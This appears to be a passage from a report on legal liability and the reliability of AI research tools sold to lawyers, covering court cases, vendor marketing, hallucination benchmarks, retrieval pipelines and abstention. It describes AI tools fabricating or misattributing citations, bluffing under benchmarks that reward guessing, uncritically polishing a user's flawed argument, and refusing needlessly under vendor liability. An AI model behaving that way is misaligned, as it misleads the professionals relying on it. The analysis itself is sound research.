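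Even for injuries, what counts as the product is unsettled. The directive covers software but not information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. A vendor might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also information. A claimant could reply that the software generated the answer, so a tool that keeps producing dangerous ones is defective. That seems the better reading for an AI tool sold to give medical advice, but no court has settled the question.

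The EU also considered a companion law that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but the European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, over her son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict. The case is little help to a firm that has only lost money, because most US states also exclude pure economic loss from product liability.

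Warnings can also protect a vendor. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. Defamation law has its own rules, but a vendor's lawyers would reasonably conclude from the case that more warnings are better.

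Regulators have acted against vendors that exaggerate. In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer. In another case, the FTC said that a program advertised as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text was 53% accurate on general content. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had sold hospitals AI for clinical notes with a claimed "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000.

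These cases punish vendors for false promises, so a vendor that promises nothing about accuracy faces little risk from them. They may still help buyers, who have more reason to believe an accuracy figure if the vendor could be punished for inventing it.

### Which rule would produce better tools?

Suppose a firm asks an AI tool 1,000 questions a year, and its lawyers miss ten wrong answers, each causing a $3,000 loss. With a better version of the tool, they would miss only four, saving $18,000 a year. If the improvement costs the vendor $10,000 per customer, it is worth making, but whether the vendor makes it depends on who bears the losses and what the firm knows.

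| Who bears the losses | If the firm can tell which version is better | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | The vendor improves the tool, because it can charge up to $18,000 more | The vendor loses $10,000 by improving it |
| The vendor | The vendor improves the tool, because it avoids $18,000 in payouts | The same |

When the professional bears the losses, the market for reliable AI depends on whether buyers can observe reliability. They learn this slowly from experience. Even if the firm eventually discovered every error, the count would vary by chance from year to year. If it called the tool good whenever it found six errors or fewer in a year, it would misjudge either version about one time in eight. Howe had owned CoCounsel for only months and had never used it this way for an appeal.

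The best argument for making vendors pay for errors is that a vendor sees far more of its tool's errors than any one customer does, and a single fix helps all customers. Vendor liability works even if buyers know nothing about the tool's reliability, although they would pay higher prices.

The argument for making professionals pay is that they can often prevent the harm with little effort. Howe could have prevented it by reading two opinions, and the vendor could not know that he hadn't read them. If vendors covered every loss, lawyers would have less reason to check the AI's work, and careful firms would pay higher prices to cover careless firms' mistakes. Clients also benefit from having one person who is responsible for the work.

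Vendor liability would also make tools refuse too often. The firm in the earlier example wanted any answer that was more than about 97% likely to be right. If the vendor earns $1 for a right answer worth $100 to the firm and has to pay the full $3,000 for a wrong one, its tool should answer only when the answer is more than 99.97% likely to be right (3,000 / 3,001). The firm would then lose many answers it wanted.

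Splitting the loss can correct the vendor's threshold for answering and prevent needless refusals. A vendor that receives 1% of the value of a right answer should pay 1% of the cost of a wrong one, or $30. Its threshold is then 30/31, the same 97% that the firm wants. But if it bears only 1% of the losses, the vendor would save just $180 a year in payouts by offering the better version of the tool, which is not enough on its own to justify the $10,000 that version costs.

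A vendor facing liability can attach a warning to every answer, which costs it even less than refusing to answer. Flagging only the few doubtful answers would save users checking time, but a notice to verify everything, which the contracts already contain, does not. If courts accepted general notices as a defense, liability would lead vendors to add more of them and do little to improve calibration. A rule that protected vendors only when their AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy would be more useful, but a court would need records of many answers to apply it.

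Making anyone but the professional pay is even harder when the tool's failure was that it didn't disagree. When CoCounsel put a false quotation in a brief, the output at least contained an identifiable error. If a lawyer brings a mistaken theory to an AI tool and it helps polish the argument, every sentence it adds may be accurate. The lawyer would have to persuade a court that the vendor had a duty to provide a tool that would object to his theory.

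## Are AI tools sold to lawyers as reliable as their makers say?

Lawyers bear most of the losses from AI errors, so they need to tell good tools from bad ones. When the first tools came out in 2023, lawyers had little evidence beyond the vendors' claims. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated US legal research, both advertised that their tools avoided the hallucinations that had embarrassed users of ChatGPT. The tools used retrieval grounding, in which the system first fetches documents and the model then bases its answer on them, usually with citations.

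### The Stanford study

In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to the two companies' tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions publicly beforehand to guard against the charge that they had picked ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

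The researchers first graded whether each answer was correct, and then whether the cited source supported it. Suppose a tool says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, the answer passes both tests. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, the answer is correct but the citation doesn't support it. The researchers counted answers like the second one as hallucinations, along with any false statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

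| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The journal version of the study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives the same accuracy figures for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. All three tools hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no access to documents. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer some questions it would otherwise have honestly declined.

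Many of the errors were hard to spot. One Westlaw answer stated the opposite of the US Supreme Court's ruling on the collateral for a fraudulent loan. Another stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no power to do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it gave them a real opinion by a different judge.

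Answer length explains roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, it would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions.

The tools did best on questions with a false premise, which come closest to testing candor. Lexis+ AI corrected a question that assumed an outdated time limit for a type of lawsuit, and cited the current law. But there were only 22 of these questions, and the grading was lenient, since a tool also got credit for replying that it had found no relevant sources. Correcting a mistaken fact is also easier than telling a lawyer that a whole argument is weak.

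### Did the researchers test the wrong product?

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI tool. It instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and templates, and found it accurate on 18% of questions. Thomson Reuters told LawSites, a legal technology news site, that researching court decisions and statutes was "not its intended use". A law firm's head of knowledge services supported this with one of the study's own examples, a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She was in the majority. Ask Practical Law AI had answered as if she had dissented, while Westlaw's main tool corrected the mistake.

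Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' three requests for access to its main tool, then gave them access after they published. LawSites reported that in the rerun, the product Thomson Reuters wanted tested was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis objected to the definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, but he did not give the figure. He also said that a new version released in late April had fixed many of the problems, and he stressed the word "linked" in the company's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A missing link is a sign to the user that the tool could not validate the citation. A link shows that the document exists, so the case offered for the imaginary judge met this standard.

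### What newer tests have found

People still quote the 2024 figures, as *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) did in October. In a May 2026 LLRX article, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of court cases, calls people who still use the study against vendors "foolish and cringe" because, he says, the tools are much better now. He is probably right that the tools have improved, but few newer tests cover the same products.

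Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to an industry-wide comparison. Its first study, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), covered seven tasks, though not legal research. The tools beat a group of lawyers at several of these tasks. On questions about documents, for example, Harvey's assistant scored 94.8%, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel 89.6% and the lawyers 70.1%. The lawyers were better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7% against 65.0% for the best tool. When Vals asked for every warranty disclaimer in a contract that had three, no tool found them all.

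The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025, tested legal research with 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. Three legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. Lawyers answering without generative AI were 71% accurate, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). That score may understate their skill, because their shorter answers sometimes left out points the graders were looking for. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was their sources, on which they scored six points higher on average.

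A lawyer could not use these results to choose between the most popular research tools, because none of them took part.

| Product | First study (February 2025) | Legal research study (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Took part in four tasks | Did not take part |
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | Withdrew after Vals had written the report | Did not take part |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | Took part in five tasks, withdrew from one | Withdrew before publication |
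| Harvey Assistant | Took part in six tasks, withdrew from one | Did not take part |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | Did not take part | Took part |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Did not take part | Took part |

Vals lets vendors withdraw at any time before publication. LexisNexis withdrew, saying that an upgrade had made its results out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). vLex also withdrew, and told LawSites that the research study was not designed for enterprise tools. Both explanations could be true, but a vendor with a bad score could say the same. Because vendors can withdraw, the published scores are probably better than those of the market as a whole. Vals also says that at least one participant is a customer.

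The best recent test of tools from the two largest vendors is narrow, and both tools did poorly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Both companies advertise tools for this kind of survey, and LexisNexis says its tool can turn weeks of research into minutes. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer wrong yes answers but found only 29% of the laws.

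The answer key, which US Department of Labor lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. The researchers had built their own tool, and 135 of its 181 apparent false alarms were real laws that the department had missed. Correcting for this raised their tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They checked only a sample of the commercial tools' apparent false alarms. Five of the 47 they checked from Westlaw were real laws, and at that rate its accuracy would rise only to about 62%. Westlaw's tool also accepted no more than 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

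The study also found that Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%, so a buyer who tried the tool on a few states would have overestimated its accuracy on national surveys.

Some users report similar problems in everyday work. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that don't support it. One answer described how Missouri courts treat temporary insanity and cited a case that did not say that. Three law librarians who compared the Lexis, Westlaw and vLex tools were more positive. According to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025), they found all three tools competent on basic questions but advised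 lawyers to treat the answers as a starting point.

### How the vendors changed their claims

Charlotin's article compares old versions of the vendors' web pages with current ones. He expected to find that all the vendors had promised hallucination-free tools and later retreated, but the record was more mixed.

His most striking example is LexisNexis, which published a post in spring 2024 titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", though the post also said the company was not promising perfection. The same address now shows a post about "Trustworthy" citations, without the opening paragraph that made the old promise. That paragraph is still on the company's Australian site.

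Casetext, the startup that created CoCounsel, made the boldest claim, that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it would answer from reliable data or not at all. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023 and later dropped this language, saying instead that CoCounsel reduces hallucinations and that users should verify everything. vLex removed a section about "safeguarding against hallucination" and adopted the slogan "trust but verify".

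Harvey, a startup that sells to large law firms, seems never to have promised that its tool would not hallucinate. It published its hallucination rate in 2024 and later published a benchmark. Harvey has grown quickly since then, so admitting errors does not seem to have ruined its business, though this doesn't show whether candor helped.

Charlotin looked only at written marketing, and he suspects that salespeople and trainers promised more. One lawyer who got into trouble said that Eve, another legal AI company, had given several presentations to the lawyer's firm and assured its lawyers that Eve's tool had safeguards to minimize hallucinations.

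At least one lawyer has told a court that they relied on LexisNexis's written promise, quoting the paragraph that the company later removed and saying it gave an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar. The company had promised only that linked citations were real, but a busy reader could easily take that to mean the answers were safe to use.

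By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to check every linked citation before using it in a filing or in advice to a client. Vendors still make bold claims, however. *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis* (Ju, 2026), a Thomson Reuters marketing article, calls CoCounsel "Fiduciary-Grade AI" that a legal team "can stake its reputation on". The company's standard contract makes no such promise. Researchers could test whether a tool was "hallucination-free", but it is hard to see what would count as evidence against "fiduciary-grade".

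### Legal products in the sanctions record

Some sanctions cases involve products made for lawyers. The brief in *Farris* came from CoCounsel, and Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Vaquill counted 587 entries for US lawyer cases, of which 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

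Without usage figures, these counts cannot show which type of tool is safer. The lawyers' accounts are also unreliable, since a respected research service makes a better excuse than a free chatbot. Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* describes a litigant who blamed fabricated citations on an "established" legal research platform, an explanation dismissed there as "utterly devoid of evidence". National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) reports another case, in which a lawyer had used two writing assistants and Lexis's citation checker, and all nine citations in the brief were wrong. The lawyer had admitted to writing it with generative AI, but that doesn't establish which tool produced the errors, or whether the lawyer ran the checker on the final draft.

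Demir reports that 933 of the database's 2,203 entries involve a real source cited for something it does not support. A promise that every linked case exists does not prevent this type of error.

### Why hidden quality favors cheap claims

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they stop selling, and the average car on the market gets worse.

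Legal AI has a similar problem. In the earlier example, a better version of a tool saved a law firm $18,000 a year and cost the vendor $10,000 to provide. Suppose every vendor now claims to sell the better version, and the firm thinks each claim has an even chance of being true. The firm will then pay at most $9,000 extra. At that price, an honest vendor loses $1,000 on each customer, while a vendor that makes the claim without improving its tool keeps the full $9,000.

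An independent test can fix this if it is accurate enough. The table assumes that the firm sees a test result, which might be wrong, and pays according to how likely it then thinks the tool is to be the better version.

| How often the test is right | Average extra price for the better version | Average extra price for the worse version | Vendor's gain from improving the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $9,000 | $9,000 | −$10,000 |
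| 80% | $12,240 | $5,760 | −$3,520 |
| 90% | $14,760 | $3,240 | $1,520 |
| 100% | $18,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

With these numbers, a test must be right about 87% of the time before vendors profit from building the better tool. A rough test lets honest vendors charge more, but vendors are still better off skipping the improvement and hoping for a lucky result.

A firm can also run its own test. If it checks 50 answers from each of two tools that hallucinate at the rates in the Stanford study, 17% and 33%, it has only about a 3% chance of ranking them the wrong way round. At half an hour per answer and $300 an hour, the test costs $7,500 per tool. But if the rates are 2% and 4%, the firm needs about 510 answers from each tool to be equally sure, which costs more than $76,000 per tool. So finding out which tool is better becomes more expensive as the tools improve, even though one may still make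 twice as many errors as the other.

Even rich firms have struggled to test these tools. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' summary of their study, mentions that the large New York firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a product without developing "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work. Vals wrote in its first report that only the largest firms can afford to run several products side by side, and that their lawyers were getting tired of pilots. Small firms have a greater need for information about reliability. Of the law firms involved in 114 US cases that Riana Pfefferkorn analyzed for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, 90% were solo practices or small firms.

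### Have public benchmarks helped?

The Stanford study has probably made vendors more careful about what they promise. Charlotin notes that after the study, it became much harder to claim that retrieval had solved hallucinations. Sanctions and bad publicity were increasing at the same time, so the study may not be the only cause.

They have done less to help buyers compare products. In theory, vendors shouldn't be able to keep their scores private for long. The vendor with the best score publishes it, buyers assume the others are worse, and the next best vendor publishes to avoid that suspicion, until only the worst stay silent. After the study, Alexi (2025) advertised its result and pointed out that many well-known companies had chosen not to take part. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters evidently thought that staying out would do them little harm. Many of their customers already subscribe to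 their databases and may be reluctant to leave over a missing test score.

Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours, and preferred it to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The benchmark rightly checks whether each source supports the claim attached to it. But Alexander is the Thomson Reuters executive responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the announcement gives neither an error rate nor any rival's score. The company has also published *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms* (Ju), which it calls an "objective" comparison of CoCounsel with Lexis, Clio, Claude and ChatGPT.

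General models now face much more open testing than legal products do. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated on 5 November, ranks 91 models that search case law and the web to answer questions written by practicing lawyers. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 55.8%. That score isn't comparable with the 80% ChatGPT scored in 2025, because the questions are different and an answer now counts only if it meets every requirement on a list that averages about nine items. A model with an independent 94% chance of meeting each of nine requirements would pass only 57% of the questions.

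The ranking also shows that price is a poor guide to performance. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.3%, but the first cost $0.59 per question and the second $23.06. These results are useful to a firm building its own research tool, but not to one choosing between Westlaw and Lexis. The ranking doesn't include their products, whose accuracy also depends on their databases and how they search them.

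None of these benchmarks tells buyers much about candor. *Legal Research Bench*, like nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Demir's experiment shows how much an accuracy score can miss. Models were given a list of legal holdings and had to pick the one for which a court had cited a case. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 88% of the time when the list included the correct holding. When Demir replaced the correct holding with "none of these" in 1,670 questions, Gemini still picked a wrong holding in 38% of them, and the five other chat models did so more often, up to 86% for GPT-4o-mini.

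## Do retrieval, citations and abstention make AI candid?

Vendors of professional AI mostly rely on retrieval and abstention to keep false statements from reaching users. Both can reduce errors, but neither was designed to make a tool disagree with its user.

### How a tool finds and cites its sources

A typical retrieval system works in five steps, and something can go wrong at each one.

1. **Index.** The vendor splits its documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A split can separate a rule from its exceptions, and a missing document stays missing in every later step.
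2. **Search.** The system converts the question in the same way and looks for passages with similar numbers, usually alongside an ordinary keyword search. A passage can resemble the question without answering it.
3. **Passages.** A second model ranks the results and keeps the best few. The passage that settles the question may fall just below the cut.
4. **Draft.** The language model writes an answer from those passages. It can misread them or fill a gap from memory.
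5. **Citation check.** Software confirms that each source exists, and in some products a model also judges whether the source supports the claim. The first check is easy, but the second requires careful reading and can be wrong.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of citation accuracy, includes a question that shows how these failures combine. A mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. He calls a witness, who will testify that the night before the assault, the mechanic talked about leaving to visit his mother, 1,000 miles away. The question is whether the jury can hear this testimony.

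It can under the US Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 803(3) makes an exception for statements about a person's current plans.

Now suppose a tool searches for rules about a defendant's own statements and finds Rule 801(d)(2), which admits a party's own statements. The rule applies only when the other side offers the statement against that party, but the index stores this condition in a separate passage. The tool answers that the jury can hear the testimony because the mechanic made the statement himself, and it cites the rule.

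The link works, the rule is real and the conclusion is correct, but the cited rule doesn't support that conclusion, because the mechanic is offering his own statement. A prosecutor who knew the rule would object. The same reasoning would give a wrong answer if the mechanic had said that he had just come back from his mother's. The tool would still call the statement admissible, although Rule 803(3) generally doesn't cover memories.

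### How often the source supports the claim

*HalluHard* contains 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The models have to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looks up each source and checks whether it exists and whether its full text supports the claim. The table shows how often two models failed, with and without web search. The programming figures are the share of whole responses that contained an invented package, function or command.

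| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |

Search helped most with medical guidelines and research papers. It did nothing for GPT-5.2 in law, and Opus 4.5 got slightly worse at programming.

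For research questions, the researchers also counted bad references separately from unsupported claims. When the models could search, only 6% to 7% of claims had a reference that didn't exist or had the wrong details. But the cited source didn't support the claim 30% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 52% of the time for GPT-5.2. One reason is that the models often couldn't open the PDF of a paper they had found, so they described papers they hadn't read in full.

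Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

These rates overstate the errors a professional would see today, because the questions were designed to cover obscure details and both models date from late 2025, several releases ago. The automated judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers only 88% of the time, though two humans agreed with each other only 93% of the time.

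Simpler failures are close to disappearing in some models. In 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would make up evidence for a figure that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5 resisted every time, GPT-5.5 98% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81% of the time. It is much easier to notice that a number is missing than that a legal rule doesn't apply.

### How a tool estimates its confidence

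A tool can abstain sensibly only if it has some measure of how likely it is to be right. Developers have three main ways to get one.

The first is to read the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the answer is a single word, its probability directly measures the model's confidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that these probabilities matched the model's accuracy well on a multiple-choice exam before post-training, but much less well afterwards. In longer answers, the probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that is certain of a filing deadline may still split its probability between "30 days" and "thirty days".

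Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If eight of ten replies give a deadline of 30 days and two give 60, the tool can report a confidence of about 80%. This works well for catching invented details, because they tend to change from one attempt to the next, as the three wrong birthdays did. It fails when a model repeats the same misconception every time. Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one.

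Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal errors, even when the question is easy. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has introduced a test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence, rewarding it when the stated figures match its actual accuracy. This costs little to run, and users can read the results easily. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) argues that trusting a model's opinion about whether it has made something up is circular, because that opinion is also model output. The objection is strong for an untested model, but weaker if the buyer can check the model's calibration against a record of past answers.

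Current tools may abstain on the wrong questions, whichever method they use. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about real but obscure ones, such as little-cited papers and the work of minor artists. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear just enough in the training text to give a guess some chance of being right. This is a problem for professionals, who ask about obscure cases and rare diseases far more often than about invented ones.

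### Why models guess, and how a penalty changes that

Some guessing comes from the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Their argument starts from the fact that a model that can write answers can also be used to judge them, by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose someone tests this judge on a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors. Then, roughly,

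error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

If the judge misclassifies 10% of the collection, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be wrong. The exact formula subtracts two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The rule would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know", but such a model would be a very poor model of ordinary language.

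Models still guess after post-training because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam. They add that bluffs are often specific, so a model will answer "September 30" when it has grounds only for "sometime in autumn".

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer and when it should say "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions and estimates a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, 70% on 20 and 30% on the other 20. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

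| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers the 80 it is at least 70% sure of | Score if it answers only the 60 it is 95% sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 71 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 62 | 54 |
| 9 | −130 | −10 | 30 |
| 30 | −613 | −199 | −33 |

With no penalty for mistakes, the model should answer every question. With a penalty of one point, it should skip the 20 questions it is least likely to get right, and with a penalty of nine, it should answer only the 60 it is most likely to get right. At a penalty of 30, which matches the law firm's prices in the earlier example, it should answer nothing unless someone checks its work. So when the penalty for errors is high, abstention is no substitute for a more accurate model.

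The Omniscience benchmark uses the one-point penalty. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Its lead comes from answering more questions correctly rather than from admitting ignorance, so a buyer would also need to see its hallucination rate.

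Popular leaderboards have started to count hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the company's main index weights accuracy on the Omniscience questions at 10% and avoiding hallucinations on them at 5%. By that formula, Fable 5.2 would gain about 2.9 points out of 100 if it said "I don't know" to every question it now gets wrong. The company also runs a legal benchmark, built with Harvey, that gives no credit to a document with even one material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

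Other parts of the index still reward appearances. Its test of long business projects counts for 15% of the index, three times as much as avoiding hallucinations. The AI graders in that test can't open the sources a report cites, so they are instructed to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed. The mechanic's tool would pass that check, because its citation to Rule 801(d)(2) is well formed.

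### Layered checks for insurance claims

Since every check misses something, some vendors combine several. Răduță and colleagues at FlowX.AI, which sells AI to large companies, describe a design for regulated businesses such as insurers. The system answers only from approved documents and follows a fixed sequence of steps. It scores how well each output is supported, withholds outputs that score too low, records everything it does and monitors quality for decline over time.

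The scoring works best on facts with a fixed place in a document. In the paper's example, a model reads an invoice and reports a total of €1,234.56. The system checks whether that exact number appears in the text (30% of the score), whether it appears next to a label such as "Total Due" (40%), whether it is formatted as a currency amount (15%), and whether it is in a plausible range (15%). The correct total scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and reports €1,243.56, only the last two checks pass, so the score falls to 0.30 and the system sends the claim to a human.

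The paper's insurer, Meridian, and its results are fictional. In the story, an automatic fix raises the share of correct outputs from 72% to 88%, still below the insurer's target of 90%.

The test used 2,700 responses from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, in which human reviewers had already marked any unsupported statements. About 65% of the responses were sound. When the system withheld the half with the lowest scores, 76% of the rest were sound. Per 100 responses, it withheld about 23 bad ones and 27 sound ones. To get that improvement, an insurer would have to send 50 of every 100 cases to its staff, including the 27 or so with sound responses.

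A second experiment weakens the case for the design's most distinctive part, matching text against the source. Răduță and colleagues argue that this is safer than asking another AI model to judge, because the judge may share the first model's blind spots. But when comparing a bad response with a good one, text matching gave the bad one the worse score only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 85% for an AI judge. Averaging the two scores did no better than using the judge alone.

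The design depends on the layers catching different errors. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors let only 1% past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same errors. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two of the six layers and cannot say how often hallucinations would reach users of the full system. They also write that their guarantees are weaker for judgment tasks, where no source contains the right answer.

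### When every citation is right and the plan is bad

Suppose the mechanic's lawyer asks a better tool to draft an argument for admitting the testimony. The tool finds Rule 803(3), describes it correctly and cites supporting cases. Every check passes, and high confidence is justified.

A candid colleague might still advise against calling the witness. The testimony shows only that the mechanic planned a trip, and the prosecutor could ask whether he ever left. If the case file contains phone records that place him near the hospital that evening, the jury will hear about those next. The lawyer didn't ask about these risks, and a citation check wouldn't catch their omission because the draft contains no false statement.

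Abstention wouldn't help the lawyer either, because the tool can already answer the legal question well enough. The lawyer needs the warning "You can do this, but I think you'll regret it." Similarly, if a doctor asks whether a drug works, a tool might accurately cite a trial of 20 patients. A candid answer would include the caveat that 20 patients are too few to settle the question.

Retrieval does help with one kind of disagreement. When the user has a fact wrong and a document shows the error, the tool can point to the document. This fits the results of the medical tests in *Why LLMs Give In* and the false-premise questions in the Stanford study.

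Retrieval can also make a tool more one-sided. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting an argument will get them, and a memo full of real citations may make the argument look stronger than it is. A vendor could have the tool always search for opposing cases too and report what it found. This would cost little, but someone would have to decide to show users results they hadn't asked for.

Developers could also test for this, but few benchmarks give models much opportunity to object. The business project test allows some candor, because an agent can abandon a task if the request is impossible or makes no sense. But the agent can't talk to the user, so if a task is possible but unwise, it can raise the problem only in the work it hands in.

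### Products that disagree

Some vendors do sell tools that criticize a user's work. Since 2019, Westlaw has offered Quick Check, which looks for relevant cases missing from a brief. Lawyers can run it on their own draft or on the other side's. When they check their own, it can turn up law that hurts their argument, which is a useful form of disagreement. There is little public evidence of how often lawyers use it that way.

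Contract review tools also find faults, but usually in someone else's work. In many, the user specifies which party they represent, and the tool flags the clauses that favor the other party. A buyer's lawyer learns what is wrong with the seller's draft, but would have to select the seller as their client to find the faults in their own.

A user can also ask almost any AI assistant to attack a plan or argue the other side. This is probably the easiest way to get criticism from today's tools, and the reply may contain a point the user had missed. But a model told to object will object to good plans as well as bad ones, so the user can't learn from the objection alone whether a plan is good. If the tool in the earlier example had objected to all 1,000 of the lawyers' conclusions, they would still have had to check every one by hand.

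Requested criticism may also be less useful to people than sincere disagreement. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

The best evidence that companies will pay for criticism comes from programming. AI code reviewers comment on proposed software changes before they go live, even when the programmer doesn't welcome the comments. CodeRabbit, which specializes in AI code review, had more than $15 million in annual recurring revenue by September 2025.

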